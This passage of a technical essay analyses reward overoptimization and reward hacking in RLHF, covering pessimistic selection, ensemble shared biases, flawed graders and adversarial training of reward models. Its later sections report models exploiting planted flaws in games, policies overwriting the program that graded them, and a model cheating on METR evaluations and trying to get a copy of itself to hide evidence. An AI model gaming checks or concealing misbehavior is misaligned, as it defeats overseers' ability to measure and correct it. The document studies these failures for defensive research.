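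Restarting also differs from the procedure behind the formula, in which each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that has already lost most of its variety may not recover even with a better reward model.

New answers help little if the same flawed judge labels them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train policies to write stories. At each step the policy writes two stories, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that one more likely relative to the other. The judges were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and then fixed. They labeled new stories throughout,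 but nobody corrected their labels. The policies' ratings under the gold judge still fell from their peaks. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge and a policy of the same size, the rating dropped from 803 to 501 on the Elo scale, which summarizes how often one contestant beats another.

Judges' accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted which one would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately, but the policies they trained had a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3 percent accuracy.

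Larger judges generally helped, as Gao and colleagues also found, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Strengthening the KL penalty did not help. With judges that answered immediately, the weakest penalty tested gave the highest gold ratings, which is a reason not to treat shrinkage, or the stronger penalty equivalent to it, as a safe default.

All of these comparisons rely on a gold judge that may itself be flawed. It belonged to the same model family as the other judges and also answered at once, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did best. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy at their peaks, it preferred the stories from policies trained with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy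 trained with the quick judge began with the same line.

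## Penalizing uncertainty, and the errors that ensembles share

Collecting new labels is one remedy for a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers. Another is to distrust its scores for such answers from the start. Pessimism does this by subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty:

lower bound = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty.

The developer ranks answers by this bound, and λ sets how cautious the ranking is. Pessimism can correct for noise, as shrinkage does, but a valid lower bound also discourages moves outside the support, where the errors may be systematic.

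### What a valid lower bound guarantees

Suppose every answer y has a true reward r(y) and a lower bound L(y) that is never higher than r(y). The developer picks the answer ŷ with the highest bound. For any other answer y,

r(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y).

The chosen answer therefore falls short of y by at most r(y) − L(y), the gap between y's true reward and its bound. If the best answer is a familiar one with a small gap, the developer loses little. This limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates or the size of the errors in the other answers' scores, even if those errors are systematic.

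For example, suppose a familiar answer scores 2 and has an uncertainty penalty of 0.5, while a strange answer scores 6 and has a penalty of 7, though its true value is 0. Subtracting the penalties gives lower bounds of 1.5 and −1, so the developer picks the familiar answer. Shrinkage with the same noise variance for both answers would still rank the strange one first.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a case in which two answers have nearly equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the answer with the higher estimate because it treats both estimates as exact. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, does the same.

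If the estimates are already correct posterior means, subtracting a further penalty for uncertainty lowers the expected reward of the chosen answer. A pessimistic developer gives up some good but unusual answers to avoid bad ones.

The guarantee also holds only if the bounds are valid. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, and each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too high. About 50 bounds will be too high, and choosing the highest bound favors those answers, which is the optimizer's curse again. With independent normal errors, a developer who wants a 95 percent chance that all 1,000 bounds hold has to subtract about 3.9 standard deviations from each estimate, compared with 1.6 for a single answer.

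*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty of individual scores with conformal prediction, a method that uses the errors on held-out examples to set the width of an interval. Such intervals cover the intended share of new cases if those cases resemble the held-out ones, but optimization tends to produce answers that don't. The experiments mainly use fixed preference datasets, and the paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

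### Mean, minimum, and mean minus variance

An ordinary reward model provides no standard errors, so developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They can then rank answers by the mean score, the minimum score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance across members. Ranking by the mean does not penalize uncertainty, though it averages out some individual errors.

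Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They give each answer's reward a probability distribution p and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach when a penalty of β × KL(Q ‖ p) is added to the average reward under Q.

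Suppose p is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The adversary's best choice is a normal distribution with the same variance and a lower mean. Lowering the mean by δ costs βδ²/(2σ²), so the total is

μ − δ + βδ²/(2σ²).

This is smallest at δ = σ²/β, where it equals μ − σ²/(2β). That is the mean-minus-variance rule with a weight of 1/(2β).

For an ensemble whose members all have equal probability, the exact formula is

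−β × log(average of exp(−score/β)).

The exact formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. Suppose five members give an answer scores of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The mean is 1.0 and the variance (dividing by four) is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.92 and the normal approximation gives 0.90. With β = 0.1, they give 0.75 and 0.50. That last value is lower than every member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over those scores could justify it.

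They nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default because a few ensemble members give little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 71 percent with five members and normally distributed scores. The variance also has to reflect real uncertainty, which standard training does not ensure. The training data usually record only which answer labelers chose, so a 51 percent preference looks the same as a 99 percent preference.

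The derivation uses the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and say that the two don't have to be equal. The weight of 1/(2β) is therefore a convenient default, and the KL penalty does not require it.

Their paper also shows that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't lead to pessimism. If the chance that an answer is "optimal" is proportional to exp(r/β), averaging over uncertainty in r gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which favors uncertain answers. If the developer instead maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty, only the mean μ matters. Subtracting the variance makes sense only if the developer suspects that p is wrong in a harmful direction or especially wants to avoid bad outcomes.

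If every answer has the same variance, the penalty lowers every reward equally and the best policy doesn't change, whereas uniform shrinkage acts like a stronger KL penalty. Pessimism works only when uncertainty differs between answers, so the measure of uncertainty has to be high where the reward model is wrong.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts well for answers like those and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so they use its squared error as the measure of uncertainty. Researchers had previously used the same kind of error to encourage reinforcement learning agents to explore, whereas Yu and colleagues subtract it from the reward.

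They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, and scored them mainly with an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the prediction network only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the method on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BBH-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates, with the best result for any number of candidates in brackets.

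| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Lowest uncertainty | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty clearly reduced overoptimization. On GSM8K, it also beat ordinary best-of-N at the best value of N, so it helped more than stopping the search early could have.

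But the uncertainty score alone did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On BBH-Hard, including the reward model's score halved accuracy. Accuracy when choosing by that score fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent as N increased, so among high-scoring answers, those with the very highest scores were less often correct. Random noise would not explain this, because a score unrelated to correctness would have given the same accuracy for every N. Yu and colleagues think that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model relies mostly on superficial signs of quality.

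A developer who knew this would have given the score no weight on BBH-Hard. The uncertainty measure could not show this, because it indicates how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether the reward model ranks familiar answers correctly.

Choosing the answer with the lowest uncertainty amounts to choosing a typical one. This works if typical answers are right more often than unusual ones, but it will tend to miss a correct answer that the policy rarely produces. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

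The choice of features matters too. When Yu and colleagues predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never rose above 74.9 percent. Prediction networks that fit the reward model's features more closely tended to do slightly worse, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

### A proof that puts all the error outside the typical region

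Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers with a normal distribution, and true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Typical answers lie in a subspace V, such as a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The reward model is exactly right about everything inside V. Its score can be written as

score = true reward + w · u,

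where u is the part of the answer that lies outside V, and w is a fixed list of weights that the reward model should not have given to it.

The error w · u can't exceed the length of w times the length of u. So if the uncertainty equals the length of u and λ is at least the length of w, subtracting λ × uncertainty always gives a valid lower bound. On average, the pessimistic choice then falls short of the best candidate by at most an amount that doesn't depend on N. Yu and colleagues show that, in idealized versions of the method, the prediction error approximately measures the length of u.

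The proof therefore assumes there is no error inside V. If the reward model overrates a confident tone, and typical answers often have that tone, confident answers get little or no uncertainty penalty. Pessimistic selection is then as likely to choose them as ordinary best-of-N is.

The setting also doesn't reproduce overoptimization. The errors are normally distributed and independent of true reward, so true reward keeps rising with N even under ordinary best-of-N. Pessimism does better only because it uses information that ordinary best-of-N ignores. Yu and colleagues say they don't intend the setting as a realistic model of language or rewards.

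### A bias that every member shares

Ensembles can fail even when the members disagree about many answers. Write each member's score as

score = true reward + shared bias + individual error.

The shared bias is the same for every member but can vary from answer to answer. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared bias. The variance across members doesn't reveal it either, because the bias shifts each score and the mean by the same amount and so cancels out of the differences between them.

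Suppose a good answer has a true reward of 1 and no shared bias, and the five members give it the scores used above, from 0.6 to 1.4. A bad answer has a true reward of 0 and a shared bias of 2, and the members score it 1.9, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 and 2.1.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Mean minus variance (weight 1) | 0.90 | 1.99 |

The bad answer wins under all three rules. A larger weight on the variance widens its lead, because the ensemble members disagree more about the good answer. With a weight of 5, the good answer scores 0.50 and the bad answer scores 1.97.

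Adding more members doesn't help much either. If the shared bias has a variance of 0.5 across answers and the individual errors also have a variance of 0.5, a single member's error has a variance of 1. The variance of the mean's error is 0.6 with five members and 0.505 with a hundred. Two independent members would bring it down to 0.5, which is lower than any number of these members can reach. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same general point about correlated judges, which add votes without adding a proportionate amount of information.

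*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the theoretical case for ensembles. It proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, gains in the proxy carry over to true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging more reward models helps. But the average can approach the true reward only if the members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, the average approaches the true reward plus that bias.

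### Twenty-five reward models per task

Real reward models can share training data, architectures and ways of extrapolating. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, to make 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing conversations as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles consistently with the source.

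Preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. The minimum or median score across the ensemble would then mean little. To address this before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

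The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about which answers were best. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Their disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, so they were less useful as checks on one another.

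Each ensemble had five members. For the Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, best-of-N beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. The differences between rules for combining scores were small. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

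Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too. True reward, as measured by a larger T5 reward model, often fell during optimization against a single reward model. With ensembles from five pretraining runs, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge.

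The ensembles failed to prevent some changes in the policies' outputs. In the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member produced a similar rate for three of the five members. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, although people had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer. In the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

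These counts show that all or most members rewarded the same habits at levels far beyond anything in the preference data. They don't measure how much quality the policies lost, since a list can be a good answer. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, disagreement between members is least reliable far from the training data, where a pessimistic rule depends on it most.

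### More varied judges

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds are a fairly weak test of ensembles. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined four models from different developers (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). Each scored the policy's solutions to GSM8K problems by the probability it gave to the word "Yes", and the reward was the average log-probability. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

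This is good evidence that different model families don't guarantee different weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about pessimistic rules, because the experiment used the mean of the judges' scores. If one judge had kept giving the policy's exploits low scores, taking the minimum might have worked better. One of the four judges was the policy itself, so its judgments could change during training.

Other studies have measured biases that many reward models share. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models change their preference when a user suggests a wrong answer, counting only cases the model had judged correctly without the suggestion. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, or a tendency to agree with the user, though the four newer models were much less sycophantic than the oldest. An ensemble of these models would therefore probably still reward some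 agreement with users' mistakes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The paper looks for the source of the bias in widely used training data. Reward models that learn from the same data can easily acquire the same bias, even if their architectures differ.

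### Distance from ordinary answers

If the models in an ensemble give similar scores to strange answers, a developer can penalize strangeness directly. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal description that keeps mainly what is relevant to preferences. They measure how far this description is from those of answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which is like a number of standard deviations but accounts for correlations between features.

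Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. Miao and colleagues penalize large distances during training and prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the space of compressed descriptions. They also monitor training by tracking the share of answers whose distance would be very unlikely for an ordinary answer.

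A distance penalty could catch some errors that every member of an ensemble shares. If all the members reward very long summaries, their scores may agree, but such summaries are still far from ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues' method has the same advantage. Neither method shows whether an unusual answer is better or worse than usual, and neither detects a bias towards answers that are already common.

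### Assuming that uncertainty bounds the error

Many pessimistic methods rely on an unstated assumption that reward models are wrong mainly where they are uncertain. Singha (2026) states it explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assuming that the average size of the reward error is at most f(model disagreement, human disagreement), where f increases with both.

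In the example of shared bias, the members' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the bad answer and 0.32 for the good one, but the errors in their means are 2 and 0. If f can use only the members' disagreement, it has to be at least 2 for the bad answer. Since f increases with disagreement, it also has to be at least 2 for the good answer. The inequality can still hold, but it no longer helps to tell the two answers apart. The assumption is useful only if errors are small wherever disagreement is small, and a shared bias breaks that condition.

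Singha's method divides an action's estimated value by

1 + model disagreement + human disagreement,

with the weights used in the experiments. Model disagreement is the standard deviation across five estimates of the action's value, and human disagreement is the standard deviation across three simulated annotators. In one set of experiments, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps that give 4 points of proxy reward but are bad according to the true reward.

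On a 10-by-10 grid, a standard reinforcement learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. Singha's agent visited them 274 times, 93.6 percent less often, and earned a mean reward of 1.23 per episode. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, so going straight to the goal would have earned about 8. The low reward suggests that the agent also often failed to reach the goal, though Singha describes it as a result of avoiding the traps.

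The larger problem is that the simulated annotators disagree about the traps by design. One gives stable rewards close to the true ones, one consistently finds the traps moderately attractive, and one gives them highly variable rewards. The experiment therefore builds in the link between disagreement and error that the method assumes. If all three annotators had found the traps equally attractive, human disagreement would have been zero.

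In a comparison of different versions of the method on a smaller grid, the ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits on average. Discounting by model disagreement alone reduced this to 4, by human disagreement alone to 9, and by both to about zero. Singha attributes the visits that remained without human disagreement to "spurious agreement" among the value estimates, the same problem that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models. Adding the discount for human disagreement solved it here because the simulated people didn't share the models' mistake.

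Singha acknowledges that real feedback reflects cognitive biases, fatigue and changing preferences, and that only tests with people can show whether disagreement captures these effects. Singha also says that if annotators consistently express discriminatory preferences, the method will preserve them.

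## Flaws in the grader that a policy learns to exploit

Unlike Singha's simulated annotators, who disagreed with one another, a fixed test suite gives the same output the same verdict every time, so there is no disagreement to measure.

Suppose a policy has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs the program on ten fixed lists. A program that only stores the ten expected answers passes all ten tests on every run. The measured variance of its score is zero, so the shrinkage factor equals 1, and the designer accepts the perfect score without adjustment.

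Repeating the tests only adds false confidence. After ten passes, a statistician who starts with a uniform prior over the share of lists that the program sorts correctly would estimate that share at 11/12, or about 92 percent. If the designer reran the tests 100 times and counted the results as 1,000 independent passes, the estimate would rise to 99.9 percent. The true share is close to zero. The 92 percent estimate would have been reasonable if someone had drawn the ten lists at random after the policy wrote the program, but this program contains the answers to those lists.

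### Random and repeatable mistakes

Graders like this are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or a second model checks each answer, usually against a reference solution or a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of the mistakes such graders make. They separate random mistakes, whose likelihood depends only on whether an answer is correct, from systematic ones, whose likelihood depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format.

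Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability p and rejects a correct one with probability q. If these errors are random, correct answers earn 1 − q on average and wrong ones earn p, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. Training still favors correct answers as long as this gap is positive. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the gap is 0.7. A designer who knows both rates can correct the average rewards by subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing the result by 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) develops corrections of this kind.

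After the correction, a pass counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. The program that stores ten answers therefore scores 1.14, the same as a correct program.

Policies often tolerate random grading errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions. It still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when no rewards were reversed. But another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

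Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic mistakes that they planted in an otherwise correct grader. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random mistakes mainly slowed learning. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy rose but levelled off early, and when the trigger word was "python" instead, accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a correct grader.

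The difference came from how the policy answered when it used each word. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling computer code and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether answers that contained a trigger before training were better or worse than average. Common triggers that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, and those that appeared in better answers led to a plateau.

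The grader's initial error rate did not predict the outcome of training. One grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. A second accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer kinds of mistake, yet training against it ended worse. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) states more generally that correcting for random mistakes requires error rates, while analyzing systematic ones requires the shape of the error.

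The experiments used simple sums with artificial errors, and real graders may have several flaws at once. But this setup isolates the effect of repeatability well, because the grader was otherwise correct.

### Errors that depend on who is searching

A designer can't reliably measure how the grader's errors are distributed by checking a sample of ordinary outputs, because a stronger search finds different errors.

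In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of finding errors in one reward model. They counted a search as successful on a prompt if it found an answer that the reward model scored above average but a stronger "gold" model scored far below average. A policy deliberately trained for too long in the ordinary way succeeded on 1.3 percent of 128 test prompts. A standard attack that replaces words with synonyms never succeeded. A policy trained specifically to find such answers, with four attempts per prompt, succeeded on all of them. The error rate measured for a reward model therefore depends on how the errors are searched for.

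Gupta and Joshi report similar results for other graders. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5 percent with repeated attempts. Another study found that some language-model judges accept answers consisting only of a stock phrase. When researchers trained a policy against such a judge, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became one of these phrases.

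But a repeatable flaw doesn't always lead to growing exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks from the MBPP collection. Some runs used MBPP's original tests, which are weak and average about three per task, and others used a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on held-out tasks, the models trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the others, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

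The share of reward that went to wrongly accepted programs was at its long-run level when training began, and it never grew. The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and could use them to predict fairly accurately which tasks would later reward wrong code. An error estimate from ordinary outputs therefore described the errors that occurred during training, which supports the statistical view. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, or 800 in a follow-up. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

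### Games with planted flaws

Researchers who study exploitation in more capable systems often have to judge from a transcript whether a model cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting the flaws themselves. They gave language models text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, along with a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the files included the solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's private instructions. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened one of these files, used the bug, or wrote to a file that fed text to its opponent.

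Twelve models played 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games each. A run counted as hacked if any of its games contained a hack.

| Planted flaw | Average share of runs with a hack | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in a hidden file | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions readable | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's instructions editable | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

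How often a model exploited one flaw did little to predict how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used a planted bug in 28 percent of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs and opened a hidden solution in 10 percent. The bug figures come from about 25 runs per model, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding it reduced the rate, but not to zero. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Averaging scores over more games would therefore not cancel the error the way it would if hacks were independent across games.

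The measure may count some behavior that wasn't deliberate hacking. The standard instructions didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But they also found reasoning in which models recalled the rules before breaking them, which suggests that many of the hacks were deliberate. The models were not trained in these games, so the results show that they already use flaws they come across, but don't show how training would change this.

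### A measurement that depends on how to count cheating

The same problem can leave evaluators unsure how capable a model is. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

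METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

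| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding cheating attempts assumes the remaining ones are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat more on harder tasks, as they did in the games. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

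More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which assumption is right. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of its competitors. This is roughly how a Bayesian would treat a measurement too unreliable to change a prior.

### Whether adversarial failure is a separate kind

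Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart by its cause, an agent with its own goals. They say such an agent can cause harm through any of the other three forms, so adversarial Goodhart doesn't require a new kind of error.

Another view is that adversarial examples require only an input that can be changed in many ways and a search through those changes. Choosing among sixteen finished summaries leaves little room for such a search, but a long text can vary in so many ways that some combination of changes will probably raise its score without improving it. The token search on reward models relied on this and involved no agent. Zhang cites another study in which best-of-N reproduced the inflated scores that a policy had gained by training against a judge. Selecting among the policy's existing outputs was enough, so it didn't have to learn the exploit.

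On this view, adversarial failure is extremal failure under stronger search. This explains most of the evidence so far, including the trigger words and the reward model whose error rate depended on the attacker, without requiring us to decide whether a policy has goals.

Two kinds of behavior fit this account less easily, and one is changing the grader itself. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy tried this early on, failed and stopped, but later tried again and succeeded. In the worst case, 99.9 percent of its attempts were hacks and it solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. One could still describe this as a search over actions, but the search changes what a given score means.

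A policy can also conceal its misbehavior. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of being evaluated. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. An audit of random outputs can estimate an error rate only if the policy behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. METR therefore says that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Concealment is the best reason to treat adversarial failure separately, because searching through a fixed set of texts cannot cause it, however extensive the search.

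In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a reward model. The policy that stopped hacking and later resumed is a small example of a change that no smooth curve would have predicted. Agents can now search for hidden tests, so extrapolating curves from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters would be risky.

### New tests and repaired graders

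Testing on new inputs is a good statistical remedy for the program that stores ten answers. Suppose a wrong program fails on 5 percent of inputs. Three random tests miss the fault 86 percent of the time, since 0.95³ is about 0.86, while 105 tests miss it less than 0.5 percent of the time. The two test suites in Zhang's experiment have roughly 3 and 105 tests.

The calculation is valid only if the new tests weren't used to write or select the program, and only if the tests don't share a flaw. A program that can read the expected answers while it runs will pass any number of new tests in the same setup.

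Larger test suites also make mistakes. Zhang inspected all 2,821 cases in which training with one model had rewarded a program that the larger suite rejected, and could confirm that the program was wrong in only about 48 percent.

A developer can also repair the grader directly. Gupta and Joshi report that one such effort reduced the rate of exploits in graders for AI agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the rate of real success. In another project, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But repairs can introduce new errors. When language models wrote replacement tests, 62 percent were defective and rejected the reference solution.

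Some repairs to a grader address a whole class of exploits. In one set of logic puzzles, policies listed the expected labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them. A grader that also checked whether a solution still worked on an equivalent version of the puzzle kept proxy reward and true reward nearly equal. The designer doesn't have to list every possible shortcut for this check, but it works only where the designer can say what must stay the same in a real solution across versions.

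### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

A reward model has no bug that a programmer can simply fix, so developers look for answers that fool it and train it on them. Bukharin and colleagues automated both steps. They trained an attacking policy to maximize

score from the target model − λ × score from a second model,

while keeping the target's score above that of a typical answer. The attacker is therefore looking for answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

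They then paired each bad answer with an ordinary one, labeled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the improved reward model for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking.

This is a substantial improvement, but the attack depends on disagreement between the two reward models, so the training doesn't remove any bias they share. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues therefore prefer to use disagreement to find bad answers for training instead of subtracting it from every reward, as a pessimistic method would.

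Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models and search-ranking models against several attacks, including small spelling changes, word swaps and inserted sentences. Robustness to one attack often failed to carry over to others. Combining the training methods worked better, and the resulting reward models reduced reward hacking when used to train policies. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is if the attacker has too few attempts, so a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety.

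*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that training can become unstable if the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains against it.

### Hacks that nobody has listed

Critics of all these methods object that nobody can list every hack in advance. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARVE*. They built 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of flaw, such as invented authorities and missing caveats, and checked whether eight reward models preferred the good answer. Every model did poorly on at least one kind of flaw. One preferred the good answer in only 21 percent of the pairs where the bad answer left out necessary caveats.

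They then repaired each model for the three or four kinds of professional-domain flaw that it handled worst. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its internal features. They used a few examples to estimate how those features differed between good and bad answers, then changed the weights so that the score responded less to that difference. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by more than 20 percentage points on average. Their results imply an average gain of only about 1 point on the other kinds, so the repair did little harm there but also gave little protection.

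Gupta and Joshi describe a similar limit in training. Retraining a judge on short outputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A fresh search then found new outputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time.

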